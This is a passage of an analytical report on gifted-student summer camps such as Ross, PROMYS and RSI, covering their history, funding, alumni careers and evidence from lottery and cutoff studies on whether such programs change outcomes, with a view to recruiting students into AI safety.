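A new camp has no former students to hire, and Ross's attempt to hand over his program shows how much this can matter. He had moved the camp to Ohio State University in 1964, and the university required him to retire in 1976. In 1975 he took the program to the University of Chicago and ran it there for four summers, expecting mathematicians there to continue with his methods.

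In the spring of 1979 Ross learned that they planned to teach an ordinary number theory course, without the open-ended problem sets and with little pressure on students to immerse themselves in mathematics. At 72, he restarted his own version at Ohio State with a tiny budget and volunteer instructors. Only one or two of the trained Chicago counselors joined him. He had to accept younger students than before and found that the method still worked for bright 13- and 14-year-olds, although some of them behaved badly in the dormitory.

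Shapiro tells this story from Ross's side and doesn't compare what students learned from the two courses, so we can't conclude that the ordinary course was worse. But Ross's successors at Chicago didn't keep his method, even after four summers of his program there.

His former students were more loyal to it. Max Warshauer, who had attended Ross three times, founded the Honors Summer Math Camp at what is now Texas State University in 1988. A year later, Stevens, David Fried, Steve Rosenberg and Marjory Baruch, all mathematicians who had been at Ross, started PROMYS at Boston University and used Ross's problems. Baruch was still teaching there in 2026, when she gave a seminar on graph theory.

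Programs modeled on PROMYS began in Oxford in 2015, India in 2023 and Italy in 2025, according to PROMYS's *What We Do*. Ross began a five-week camp in China in 2016. Most of its students were Chinese, but most of the counselors and instructors came from America, presumably because the people who knew the method were there.

Ross also started programs through colleagues in Heidelberg and Bangalore in the 1970s. In his history, Shapiro gives no dates for them and asks alumni for details, which suggests that they didn't last. An Australian summer school that Ross advised still runs, but it existed before he became involved. So founders who attended a camp themselves have the better record, but that record is short and might omit an alumni camp that failed after two summers.

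### Four weeks in a laboratory

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who developed the US Navy's nuclear fleet, thought American schools gave high-achieving students too little chance to excel. He and Joann DiGennaro founded RSI's parent organization in 1983, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *Celebrating 35 Years of Excellence* (2018), although other accounts say 1984. Its first $250 was Rickover's fee for a university lecture. Julian Stanley, who created the SAT talent search, was at one time a trustee.

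RSI lasts six weeks. The Center for Excellence in Education gave this timetable for 2019:

| Week | Activity |
|---|---|
| 1 | Classes and guest lectures |
| 2–5 | Guided research in a laboratory |
| 6 | Writing a paper and giving a talk |

RSI's organizers match students with mentors who work in their areas of interest. MIT says the mentors include scientists and engineers at universities, hospitals and companies. In the final week, students present their results to one another and to a panel of judges. RSI had 100 students in 2024, up from 80 in 2018.

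Four weeks allows about 20 working days of research, so a student who spends the first ten looking for a question will have little to report. The mentor therefore needs to have a question ready before the student arrives. It should be new but small enough to finish in a month, and the equipment or data should already be available. An organizer who copies RSI should settle the projects with the mentors in the spring. Little of this preparation can happen during the first week of classes, because the students will soon go to laboratories in different fields.

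Students also learn from the fixed ending. Experiments often fail, but a student whose experiment failed still has to write a paper and explain to the judges what happened.

### What each design demands

At Ross and PROMYS, students practice the same cycle many times: they calculate examples, guess a rule, try to prove it and revise the proof. The staff can check the result because they already know the mathematics. RSI students go through a longer cycle once, on a question whose answer nobody knows. They learn to use a laboratory's tools and to write for other scientists, but the mentor usually has to choose what to study, which is the most important decision.

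| | Ross | PROMYS | RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Number theory problem sets | Number theory problem sets, then team research for returning students | One research project |
| Main guide | A counselor with 4–6 students | A counselor with 3–4 students | A scientist or engineer |
| Length | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks, including 4 of research |
| Fee in 2026 | $7,500 | $8,000 | None |

RSI depends much more on outsiders than Ross and PROMYS do. If a Ross counselor drops out in June, the others can each take an extra student, but if an RSI mentor drops out, a student has no project and the organizers have a few days to find another scientist in the same field. The quality of an RSI student's summer also depends heavily on one busy mentor, whereas a PROMYS student with a poor counselor can ask dozens of other people.

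Stevens told Jackson in the 1990s that research apprenticeships were a wonderful idea for laboratory sciences but "unrealistic for most of mathematics." A beginner can run a useful experiment before she fully understands the theory behind it, but proving a new theorem without knowing the old ones is much harder.

PROMYS has since included research by saving most of it for the second summer. Professional mathematicians propose problems, and returning students work on them in teams of four with a mentor. In 2026 there were six projects for about 20 returning students, so PROMYS needed far fewer mentors than if each student had worked alone. First-year students can join simpler group projects guided by a counselor and a faculty member. This looks like the best model for a new program with a few good researchers and many keen beginners.

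An AI safety camp could copy Ross's timetable more easily than it could find a subject that suits it as well as number theory. Number theory has centuries of settled results, so the staff can write a false statement and know exactly how a student might repair it. AI safety has far fewer settled results, so a camp using Ross's format would probably have to teach the mathematics or computer science behind the field instead. Students at a camp modeled on RSI could work on open problems in AI safety from the first summer, but the camp would take up the time of researchers, who are already in short supply.

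Ross lasted eight weeks until 2011. Ohio State then moved the start of its autumn term to August, so the camp had to finish before August and was cut to six weeks. Nobody seems to have chosen six weeks as the ideal length. Some students suggested making up the lost time with weekend problem sets.

### Who pays

The Ross program relied almost entirely on NSF grants for more than two decades. The grants came from a summer science training program that grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. They sometimes covered only students entering their last year of high school, and the NSF would not pay for anyone to attend the same camp twice. Arnold Ross thought these limits were misguided because his method needed returning students, so he found other money for them.

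National Science Foundation (NSF) funding faltered in the 1980s and recovered in 1988 with a program called Young Scholars. The program helped start PROMYS with a grant of $257,896 for the summers of 1989 and 1990. The NSF record of the grant mentions 12 counselors and 10 faculty members. The planned problem sessions, in five groups of about ten, suggest around 50 students. If so, the grant provided about $2,600 per student each summer, when prices were less than half what they are now.

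By the mid-1990s, Young Scholars was spending about $10 million a year on 114 programs with roughly 5,000 students. The NSF ended it in 1996. Jackson found several possible reasons but could not establish how much each mattered. A white student had sued over her exclusion from a related NSF camp for minorities, which made summer programs politically awkward. An evaluation of Young Scholars, discussed in the section on whether programs change outcomes, had been lukewarm. The NSF also preferred to fund new ideas and larger programs that trained teachers as well.

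To survive, Ross got a single grant from the National Security Agency and started a small endowment, while PROMYS used money left over from earlier grants and support from Boston University. Warshauer had to raise fees at his Texas camp, where about half of the students could not have attended without financial help. Donald Goldberg, who had been a student and counselor at a math camp at Hampshire College, closed the camp he ran at Occidental College in California.

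Jackson also explains why host universities rarely offer summer camps permanent funding. Exceptional students usually choose more prestigious colleges, so a camp that attracts them may do little to help its host recruit strong applicants.

Private donors now matter more. Ross's supporters include the American Mathematical Society and two trading firms, Jane Street and Citadel, according to enrichment.kids' *Ross Mathematics Program*. Families also pay the fees shown in the table, but PROMYS is free for American families who earn less than $80,000 a year, according to Blueprint4's directory entry *PROMYS (Program in Mathematics for Young Scientists)*. The fees don't show the full cost per student, since donors cover part of it and many families pay less than the listed price.

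RSI is free to attend, which removes one obstacle for poorer students but makes the program entirely dependent on donors. In 2018, the investment firms Citadel and Two Sigma and the drug company Regeneron sponsored events at the 35th anniversary of RSI's parent organization.

### Why Ross left Ohio State

Ross ended its long association with Ohio State in 2018 because of the university's rules on supervising minors. Shapiro says the rules became stricter each summer, until the camp's counselors could no longer provide the required supervision. The camp relied on these counselors, who were mostly students themselves, to teach during the day and look after the dormitory at night.

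PROMYS divides these jobs between Boston University's residential staff, who supervise each floor, and PROMYS counselors, who live nearby and concentrate on mathematics. All counselors and faculty pass background checks and receive training from the university. A similar arrangement might not have satisfied Ohio State, but a new organizer should agree on supervision with the host university before hiring anyone, because the teaching method depends on letting young adults spend long evenings with teenagers.

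After the break, Ross's leaders set up a nonprofit foundation to manage its money and moved the camp to Ohio Dominican University in Columbus. The camp ran online in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, then returned in person in 2022 with a second site at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana. For 2026, the Ross Program's *What is the Ross Mathematics Program?* announced sessions at Rose-Hulman and at Otterbein University in Ohio from June 14 to July 24.

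PROMYS also ran in 2026, from June 28 to August 8 at Boston University. According to Blueprint4, RSI scheduled its session at MIT for the same six weeks, so a student admitted to both had to choose.

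## What camp alumni go on to do and what draws them there

Most PROMYS alumni work in mathematics, computing or engineering, according to the only nearly complete count that any of the three older programs has published. Ross and the Research Science Institute mainly publish praise and the names of famous alumni. Other research suggests that the interests behind such careers are often visible by age 13, and that colleges and employers later redirect many people. A camp therefore has limited room to steer students toward a problem its organizers have chosen (premise 4).

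### What PROMYS knows about its alumni

PROMYS had 2,094 students and counselors between 1989 and 2024. According to its *Alumni Outcomes*, the camp knows where 97 percent of them studied after high school and has recent education or career information on about 90 percent. More than half went to Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Yale, Berkeley or Caltech. About 60 percent majored in mathematics, sometimes along with another subject.

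About half of the alumni earn doctorates, and 56 percent of those doctorates are in mathematics. About 28 percent of alumni therefore earn a mathematics doctorate, compared with 22 percent of the olympiad contestants described earlier. About one in ten alumni is a professor, and 129 of these 205 professors teach mathematics.

| Field of work | Share of PROMYS alumni |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | About a third |
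| Computer science or engineering | About a third |
| Finance, investment banking or consulting | 14% |
| Other sciences | 8% |
| Medicine | 6% |
| Law | 3% |

Some people belong in more than one row, since a mathematician at a trading firm works in both mathematics and finance.

PROMYS has career data on 90 percent of its alumni, so the missing tenth can't change the overall shares much. If a third of the alumni it has data on work in mathematics, the share among all alumni must be between 30 and 40 percent.

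The doctorate figure is harder to interpret because most people who attended in the past decade are too young to have finished a doctorate. If PROMYS means half of all its alumni, the rate among older alumni must be around 70 percent. More likely, it means half of those who are old enough, or it includes people still working toward the degree, as it does when it counts doctorates among the schoolteachers it has trained.

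PROMYS also counts its counselors as alumni. Many were once students there, but some first came as undergraduates already committed to mathematics, and they raise the averages. A recruiter who wants to know what happens to sixteen-year-olds would need separate figures for people who first came as students. (Whether the camp caused any of these careers is a question for the next section.)

### Famous names from Ross and RSI

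Ross should have the most to report because it has run since 1957, but it has no published count of what its alumni went on to do. Shapiro writes that alumni "have submitted reports that verify the value of this sort of training," but people who loved the camp are more likely to send such reports. Ohio State University's *Celebrating the Legendary Ross Program* says alumni include some of the brightest stars in science, mathematics, business and the arts, but gives no numbers.

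RSI has published one figure on its alumni's careers. In the Center for Excellence in Education's *Eighty-Four High School Students Selected* (2015), RSI's president said that it had nearly 2,300 alumni and an "80% STEM career retention rate." The announcement doesn't include the number of alumni who replied or a list of the jobs that counted. If 500 of the 2,300 answered a survey and 400 of them worked in STEM, the organizers could report 80 percent, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 17 to 96 percent.

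Even the number of alumni is uncertain. RSI had 2,300 alumni in 2015 and was admitting about 80 students a year, so it should have had about 2,600 by 2018. The Center for Excellence in Education said that year that there were nearly 3,000. It may have included students from RSI's programs abroad or rounded up.

RSI's best-known alumni include Feng Zhang, a developer of the gene-editing technology CRISPR, and Ben Silbermann, who co-founded Pinterest. The Center for Excellence in Education's *Alumni Honors* also names Terence Tao, who attended in 1989. But Tao is also one of SMPY's most famous participants, so adding up the successes of different programs will count some people twice.

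By the early 1990s, the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national research contest for high school students, had produced 2,080 finalists. They had won five Nobel Prizes and two Fields Medals, according to Marsa, in *Do High School Science Competitions Predict Success?* Marsa also lists 28 elections to the National Academy of Sciences, which went to little more than 1 percent of the finalists. These honors show that the contest attracted some extraordinary students, but we would need other data to know what the rest of the finalists went on to do.

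A program can learn more about its alumni without relying on them to answer surveys. Rockefeller University in New York used college enrollment records to follow 6,814 past applicants to its outreach programs (*Rockefeller Outreach shares insights on how to keep young students in science*, Rockefeller University, 2026). It also surveyed alumni of its summer research program, but only 63 answered. RSI and Ross have decades of application files and could also use enrollment records to follow their past applicants.

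### Interests and values at 13

A child's values at 13 help predict her field in middle age. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence 35 Years Later*, studied 677 SMPY participants who had taken both the SAT and the Study of Values questionnaire.

The questionnaire measures the relative weight a person gives to six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. A child can score higher on one value only by scoring lower on another, so a thirteen-year-old who cares a great deal about both theory and helping people may get the same theoretical score as one who cares only moderately about everything.

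SMPY's researchers had combined the SAT and questionnaire scores into a formula that best separated people by the degrees they held at 23. In one pattern, mathematical ability went with scientific values, and in another, verbal ability went with humanistic values. Bernstein and colleagues applied the same formula to careers at about 50. They counted people as eminent if they had done something rare, such as becoming a full professor at a research university, a Fortune 500 executive or a prize-winning writer, and about 10 percent of the group had. The formula still distinguished people who became eminent in one field from those who became eminent in another, and it gave similar results for 605 of SMPY's graduate students.

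This is a demanding test because the researchers chose the formula long before they knew how the careers would turn out. But 10 percent of 677 is only about 68 people, and dividing them by field leaves small groups.

The result suggests that it would be hard for a camp to turn a future novelist into a mathematician. It is much weaker evidence about turning a future number theorist toward AI safety, because Bernstein and colleagues predicted broad fields, while a recruiter wants to influence which problem someone chooses within a field. Number theory and AI safety both suit someone with strong mathematical ability and a liking for theory, so the move might not require any change in what the Study of Values measures.

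According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, Benbow concluded from the study that it makes sense to help gifted children develop early in the fields that suit them, "if they so choose." Her advice is to follow the child's interests, so it doesn't support an organizer who has already decided which problem the child should work on.

### Why science students left

Many winners of science contests left science, even though each had shown more than interest by completing a research project. This evidence is relevant to the Research Science Institute (RSI) because ten of its students were among the 40 finalists in the 2009 Science Talent Search, then sponsored by Intel, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *10 Research Science Institute Alumni Named Finalists* (2009).

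The education researcher Rena Subotnik followed about 100 semifinalists from the 1983 contest. Nearly all had intended to become scientists. By their early thirties, about half were still in science, many of them in medicine or engineering, and only a few had established academic research careers. Science News reported these results in 1997. Its publisher ran the contest and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people left science.

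Women left science earlier than men. By 1988, when most had finished college, 15 of the 37 women still in the study had left science, compared with seven of the 57 men. Men more often left or had doubts during graduate school and the temporary research jobs that follow it, when they worried about salaries, funding and finding permanent work.

Some students left science because of their college courses. One former semifinalist had loved doing research for the contest but found that introductory biology and chemistry would mean three years of memorizing facts. Another worked in a laboratory where her job "ended up being cutting out fish eyes." She finished her science degree but became a business writer. Students who stayed in science were more likely to have had a scientist take an interest in them.

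These stories suggest that a good camp may make ordinary first-year courses seem duller to students who have spent a summer investigating their own questions. Subotnik didn't test this, but a camp could easily help its alumni choose a college and find a mentor there.

In *Mathematically Facile Adolescents with Math-Science Aspirations*, Webb, Lubinski and Benbow followed a larger group, 1,110 SMPY participants who at about 18 planned to major in mathematics, science, engineering or medicine. About 17 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women took degrees in something else, most often business or economics. The 86 people who explained the change could give more than one reason. Of these, 78 percent said their interests had changed, 39 percent said the subject wasn't what they had expected, 26 percent found the program too difficult, and only 13 percent mentioned poor career prospects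 or pay.

Test scores were weak predictors of who would leave. The best predictor was how many advanced mathematics and science courses a student had taken in high school, followed by whether her favorite course was in one of those subjects. Students who gave more weight to social values were also more likely to leave. Together, the measures explained only about 11 percent of the difference between those who stayed and those who left. Values may matter more than this figure suggests, because fewer than a quarter of the participants had taken the values questionnaire at 13 and Webb and colleagues had to estimate most of the scores.

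The link with social values might help AI safety recruiters. If some mathematically able students leave because they want their work to help people, a technical problem that clearly does so could keep them. AI safety would then be easier to recruit for than pure mathematics. This is a guess, since the study didn't offer anyone such a problem.

Some people who changed subject later returned to science. Of those who had taken other degrees, 17 percent were working in mathematics, science or medicine by age 33, while 26 percent of those with science degrees were working outside those fields. Across both groups, about 59 percent of the people who had planned on science at 18 were in a scientific, technical or medical job at 33. Management was the most common occupation among the rest.

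The people who left science were about as satisfied with their careers as those who stayed. Lubinski and Benbow argue that we should see mathematically gifted people working outside science as "a contribution to society, not a loss of talent." This is fair from the point of view of the people themselves, and perhaps of the country. But a recruiter looking for people to work on one problem has a narrower goal, which isn't met when someone becomes an executive, even a happy one.

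### Trading firms and AI companies

Wall Street was already tempting science students when Subotnik's group graduated in the late 1980s. Today's trading firms use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, so they want mathematicians in particular. Amann (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* that some new graduates and PhDs were getting million-dollar pay deals from these firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same small group.

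Starting packages at the top trading firms usually range from $350,000 to $500,000, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (2026). One headhunter reported seeing an entry-level offer of $1.5 million, but headhunters benefit when people expect high pay, so the usual range is a better guide. Even within that range, a student who chose a doctorate over a trading firm would give up a great deal of money.

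Some of these firms meet students through the camps. Jane Street and Citadel support Ross, and both helped sponsor the 2023 anniversary of RSI's parent organization, as did Two Sigma, according to the Center for Excellence in Education. At the 2018 anniversary, Citadel's chief data scientist spoke at a lunch the company had paid for, and Regeneron's director of talent acquisition welcomed alumni. The sponsors may want to support mathematics education, but they also get to meet people they would like to hire.

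Sponsorship alone doesn't show that the firms change anyone's career. PROMYS reports that 14 percent of its alumni work in finance or consulting, less than half the share in mathematics. It doesn't separate recent alumni from those who attended in the 1990s, when trading firms were smaller, so outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising.

Employers probably have more influence during college. Optiver, a trading firm, sponsors chess grandmasters, holds events on campuses and invites students to visit its offices. It fills about 70 percent of its graduate jobs through internships and plans to fill all its junior jobs that way. A headhunter said a profitable trading desk might offer an intern $700,000 to stay. An AI safety recruiter who meets a student at 16 and then loses touch will have little influence when the student gets an offer like that at 21.

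A camp alumnus who joins an AI company such as OpenAI might work on making models safer, on making them more powerful, or on each at different times. A table of employers therefore can't show whether a placement was successful, and an AI safety camp that wants to measure its results will have to ask alumni what they work on.

People also move between these industries. Jeremy Mardon earned a doctorate in particle physics, studied dark matter at Stanford, and then spent a decade at the trading firm G-Research, so a count taken five years ago would have put him in finance. According to McMurray's *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*, he has now joined BeyondMath, a small AI company that works on physics.

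### What friends from camp built

Camps also introduce students to people they may work with for decades. PROMYS says that many alumni mentor one another and that some publish research together. It doesn't name any papers, so an outsider can't tell how often alumni publish together or whether they would have met in graduate school anyway.

The best-documented project by camp alumni is PROMYS, another camp, which former Ross students founded, as described earlier. At least four more Ross alumni later became involved: Tom Roby, Keith Conrad, Robert Pollack and Jared Weinstein. Weinstein also taught the first session of Ross's camp in China. These alumni helped keep Ross's way of teaching in use after he retired.

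Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang met at Canada/USA Mathcamp in 2008, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Cherry Hill man who befriended Sam Bankman-Fried as a teen* (2023). They went to MIT together, shared a room for three years and founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. Sam Trabucco, whom they had met at the camp in 2010, became co-chief executive of Alameda Research, a trading firm the pair had also founded. The newspaper noted that Trabucco had not been charged with any wrongdoing.

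FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Alameda had borrowed billions from FTX's customers' deposits. Wang pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against his friend Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried wanted to shut down trading firm Alameda* (Schwartz, 2023) reports Wang's account that, soon after FTX opened, he and another engineer wrote code that let Alameda's balance fall below zero, which no other trader was allowed to do. Wang said he later gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line at Bankman-Fried's direction. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023.

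Mathcamp taught these teenagers mathematics, and there is no evidence that it gave Bankman-Fried his goals. His parents introduced him to moral philosophy when he was young, according to the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Both parents were Stanford law professors and consequentialists, meaning they judged actions by their results. His first job after MIT was at Jane Street. Mathcamp contributed by introducing him to a gifted programmer who trusted him.

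That trust may have made it easier for Wang to go along with the fraud, though people also commit fraud with colleagues they met at work. People remember the stories of this company and PROMYS because they are unusual, and neither shows how often camp friendships end well or badly. But an organizer who hopes that alumni will keep working together should expect the friendships to serve whatever goals the alumni later adopt, including some the camp would reject.

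### From a subject to a purpose

Jacob Tsimerman won gold medals for Canada at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2003 and 2004, the second with a perfect score, according to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). He became a professor at the University of Toronto and won a Fields Medal in July 2026. On the day of the award, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he planned to work on AI safety.

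According to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), Tsimerman had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone and had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI. He was responding to what AI had become 22 years after his last olympiad. The contest had identified someone who would be valuable to the field, but it had not given him this motivation. A recruiter could take this as a reason to keep in touch with medalists, or as a sign that some of the best will come without being asked.

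Camps may influence what students study more than why they study it. PROMYS reports that some of the earliest students from its Oxford camp, which teaches number theory, are now working on doctorates in mathematics, and that "perhaps unsurprisingly these include several number theorists." This is only a hint, because there is no count or comparison with similar students who spent the summer elsewhere, and students who already liked number theory were more likely to apply. It is still the closest thing in the older camps' records to evidence that a summer can affect which problems a mathematician chooses.

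If the hint is right, a camp that taught teenagers to work out what happens inside a neural network might lead a few of them to specialize in it. They could use that skill to make AI systems safer, but trading firms would also pay them well for it.

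## Whether programs change outcomes or only select strong students

About half of PROMYS alumni earn doctorates. So did 44 percent of the SMPY students in the top 1 in 10,000, whom researchers chose by exam score rather than camp admission. Evidently, very able teenagers often earn doctorates without PROMYS, so the camp's high rate doesn't by itself support premise 3.

The comparison doesn't show that PROMYS has no effect, either. Many SMPY participants took fast-paced courses, so their results don't show what happens without a program. The typical PROMYS student may also be less exceptional than one child in 10,000, in which case matching the SMPY group would be impressive. SMPY's 44 percent includes degrees in medicine and law, while more than half of the PROMYS doctorates are in mathematics.

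The best way to measure a program's effect is to assign places by lottery, because then only chance determines which applicants get in. The next best is to compare applicants just above and just below an admissions cutoff. Matching participants with similar people who did not take part is weaker, since the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Comparing participants with non-participants without matching them is weaker still.

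### A lottery for places at MIT

The strongest evidence comes from three summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for students about to start their last year of high school. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2024), in *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, followed 2,084 applicants from the summers of 2014 to 2016 until six years after high school. They call the host only an elite technical university in the Northeast, but Robles (2015), in *Influencing College Matriculation and Application Behavior*, had described the trial while it was under way and named MIT. The lottery had four possible results:

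- six weeks on campus, with courses in mathematics, physics, life sciences and the humanities, laboratory tours and college counseling (231 students)
- one week on campus, with an engineering project and shorter versions of the other activities (308 students)
- six months of online projects and discussions, including five days on campus (472 students)
- no place in any of the three (1,073 students).

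Each year MIT narrowed more than 2,000 applicants to between 600 and 750 before drawing lots. It wanted its highest-ranked applicants to get something, so in most years their lottery only decided which of the three programs they would attend. The remaining applicants got either the online program or nothing. There was therefore no direct comparison between six-week students and equally ranked students who got no place. Cohodes and colleagues had to build one in two steps, using the online program as a link:

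effect of six weeks = (six-week − online, among the top-ranked) + (online − no place, among the rest)

For enrollment at MIT, the two steps were 11 and 4 percentage points, for a total of 15. This total is correct only if the online program would have helped the top-ranked applicants as much as it helped the others. Higher-rated students gained more from the online program on one outcome, graduating from an elite college, so the method may slightly understate the effect of six weeks on campus for that outcome.

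The table gives the results after adjusting for these differences in ranking. "Elite" colleges, which include MIT, are those in the most selective category of a well-known college guide.

| Outcome | No place | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at MIT | 6% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Enrolled at any elite college | 48% | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
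| Bachelor's degree from an elite college | 43% | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | 64% | 64% | 55% |

These are the effects of being offered a place. About 13 percent of the students offered the six-week program turned it down, so the effects on those who went were probably a little larger. Many students without a place went to other summer programs, such as Girls Who Code. The trial therefore compared MIT's programs with the other options open to ambitious teenagers, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to start another camp.

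The shift toward elite colleges is well established, but the rise in STEM degrees is less certain. Depending on the method, the estimates for the two campus programs range from 8 to 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* summarizes an earlier analysis, which estimated that the six-week program increased STEM degrees by 20 points after five years, when only two of the three groups of students had reached that stage. The true effect is probably positive, but the 12-point estimate is too uncertain to base a budget on.

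### How a summer changed where students applied

The programs seem to have worked mainly by changing where students applied to college. Of the students offered the six-week program, 78 percent applied to MIT, compared with 32 percent of those without a place. Students offered a place were also less likely to apply to just one college. They enrolled at better colleges and graduated at roughly the rates expected for those colleges. The exception was the six-week group, whose gain in six-year graduation was only about half that expected from their colleges' usual rates.

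MIT's acceptance rate was also about 14 percentage points higher for applicants from the six-week program. These students may have written better applications, or MIT may have trusted students it had already taught. Either way, some of the rise in MIT enrollment came from MIT's own admissions decisions, and a camp without a host university couldn't offer that advantage.

The evidence that students gained much mathematical skill is weaker. That autumn, students who had been offered places did slightly better on a calculus question, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They also reported better study habits and more practice at looking after themselves, though only 65 percent of the students without a place answered this survey, compared with 85 to 90 percent of the others. The enrollment and degree results don't have this problem because they come from official records.

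The trial also has some bearing on premise 4. At the end of the summer, 93 percent of students planned to major in a STEM subject, whether or not they had been offered a place. The programs therefore didn't noticeably increase the number of students who planned to study STEM. They helped students carry out their existing plans, which is valuable, but a recruiter wants to change those plans.

Program length seems to have mattered little. The six-week program cost about $15,000 per student and the one-week program about $2,000, yet the estimated gain in STEM degrees was about the same. If both gains were 12 percentage points, each extra STEM degree would have cost roughly $125,000 with the longer program and $17,000 with the shorter one. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that one week is as good as six, but the lower cost is a good reason to try the shorter program first when the goal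 is to change where students apply.

MIT's applicants were strong students. Their mathematics scores averaged about two standard deviations above the national mean, which puts a typical applicant in the top 2 or 3 percent. But the selection committee also looked for students who faced obstacles, such as attending a high school that sent fewer than half of its graduates to four-year colleges. About 35 percent of the applicants in the trial were Black and 43 percent were Hispanic. About 39 percent received free or reduced-price school lunches, and 24 percent had no parent who had attended a four-year college.

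Ross and PROMYS choose students mainly for their work on proof problems, and many of the students they attract already know how to get into a leading university. More than half of PROMYS alumni went to one of seven famous universities. Among applicants to MIT's program who didn't get a place, fewer than half enrolled at any college on a much longer elite list. Telling a student to apply to MIT can make a big difference if nobody has suggested it before, but it makes none if she already plans to apply.

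### Applicants just above and below a cutoff

Boston and New York have public high schools, called exam schools, that admit students by competitive examination. Their students do extremely well. When *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2012) was written, Stuyvesant in New York had the highest average SAT scores in its state, and Boston Latin School had the fourth highest of any public school in Massachusetts. The paper examined six exam schools, including these two, to estimate how much of this success came from the schools.

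Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 80 on its entrance exam. A student with 80 and another with 79 are almost equally able, and a lucky guess may have decided which of them got in. We can plot every applicant's score on a state test some years later against her entrance score. The line will slope upward, because stronger students do better on both tests. If attending the school raises scores, the line should also jump at 80. If there is no jump, the school's high average comes from the students it admitted.

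Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It doesn't require a lottery, but it measures the effect only on students near the cutoff and requires many of them. Boston applicants could rank three exam schools, so a student could qualify for one and attend another. For each school, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore kept only the applicants for whom that school's cutoff decided the offer.

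At each Boston cutoff, getting an offer raised the average earlier mathematics score of a student's classmates by about half a standard deviation. But students' own later scores hardly changed. In New York, the estimated effect of an offer on the state English exam was 0.01 standard deviations, and anything above about 0.03 was unlikely. An effect of 0.03 would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Many New York students turned down their offers, so the effect of attending could have been about twice the effect of an offer, which would still be tiny.

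The Boston results were similar for mathematics, the SAT and the most popular Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level material. Offers also had little effect on whether students went to college or how selective their colleges were. College attendance did not clearly jump at any of the three schools' cutoffs. About 60 percent of applicants just below the cutoff for the least selective school went to college, compared with 90 percent of those just above the cutoff for the most selective, but this difference does not show that the schools raised attendance.

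Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also found no consistent gains from an exam school offer among applicants who had scored in the top quarter on earlier state tests but happened to do only moderately well on the entrance exam. They studied this group separately because an exam school might mainly help its best students, who are nowhere near the cutoff. On the earlier tests, these applicants were well ahead of the average exam school student.

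Students who narrowly missed Boston Latin School usually went to Latin Academy, another exam school, so comparing students on either side of that cutoff mostly measures the difference between two excellent schools. The O'Bryant school, the least selective of the three, is the only one where everyone who missed the cutoff went to an ordinary Boston school. Gains were small there as well. Across the three schools, however, Black and Hispanic students seemed to gain about 0.17 standard deviations in tenth-grade English.

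Studies of selective schools abroad have had mixed results, including large gains in Trinidad and Tobago and none in a Chinese study that used lotteries. The American result is still a reason to doubt that grouping able teenagers together is enough to make them more able. It is weaker evidence about camps that teach unusual material, because a state test wouldn't detect what students learn from six weeks of number theory, just as it doesn't detect the Latin they learn at Boston Latin School. The study also didn't track whether students went into research careers.

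### Children who skipped a grade

Camps can also help students move through school faster. Skipping a grade is the simplest form of acceleration, and SMPY has unusually long records of children who did it. *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) drew on 3,467 SMPY participants and matched 363 who had skipped a grade with 657 who had not. It used propensity scores, which estimate each child's chance of skipping a grade from recorded characteristics such as test scores and family background. This let it compare children who skipped with children who seemed about equally likely to skip but didn't.

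The grade skippers were about twice as likely to earn a STEM doctorate and 1.6 times as likely to hold a patent. They also published earlier and had more citations by age 50. The pattern was weaker among women, who more often took degrees in medicine or law.

Some of the advantage comes from time, since a person who finishes school a year early has had an extra year of career by any given age. That can explain earlier publications and some of the citations, but hardly twice as many doctorates. Unmeasured differences between students are a more serious problem. Two girls might have the same scores and equally educated parents, but one pesters her teachers for harder work until they move her up a grade, while the other is content to read under her desk. They look identical in the records, but the first girl may be more likely to get a doctorate whether or not she skips a grade.

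MIT's programs offer a rare chance to check matching against a lottery. Before the trial, Robles used matching and similar methods on applicants from 2006 to 2013, drawing on inside knowledge of how MIT selected them. She estimated that the six-week program raised enrollment at MIT by about 33 percentage points. In the lottery, the estimated effect of an offer was 15 to 17 points, or perhaps 17 to 20 for students who accepted. The program or its applicants could have changed between the two studies, but differences between students that matching missed probably explain much of the gap. If a careful study with inside knowledge could overstate an effect by more than half, studies of grade skipping could easily have done the same.

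The same doubt applies to SMPY's research on "educational dose," the amount of advanced science and mathematics that a student gets before college. A 2010 study by Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and colleagues followed 1,467 participants for 25 years, counting experiences such as advanced courses, research projects and competitions. Those with a larger dose were more likely to have STEM doctorates, publications and patents. The researchers see this as support for giving gifted children more opportunities, and they may be right. But teenagers choose many of these activities themselves, and those who sign up for several are likely to be the ones who love science most.

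### Acceleration and happiness

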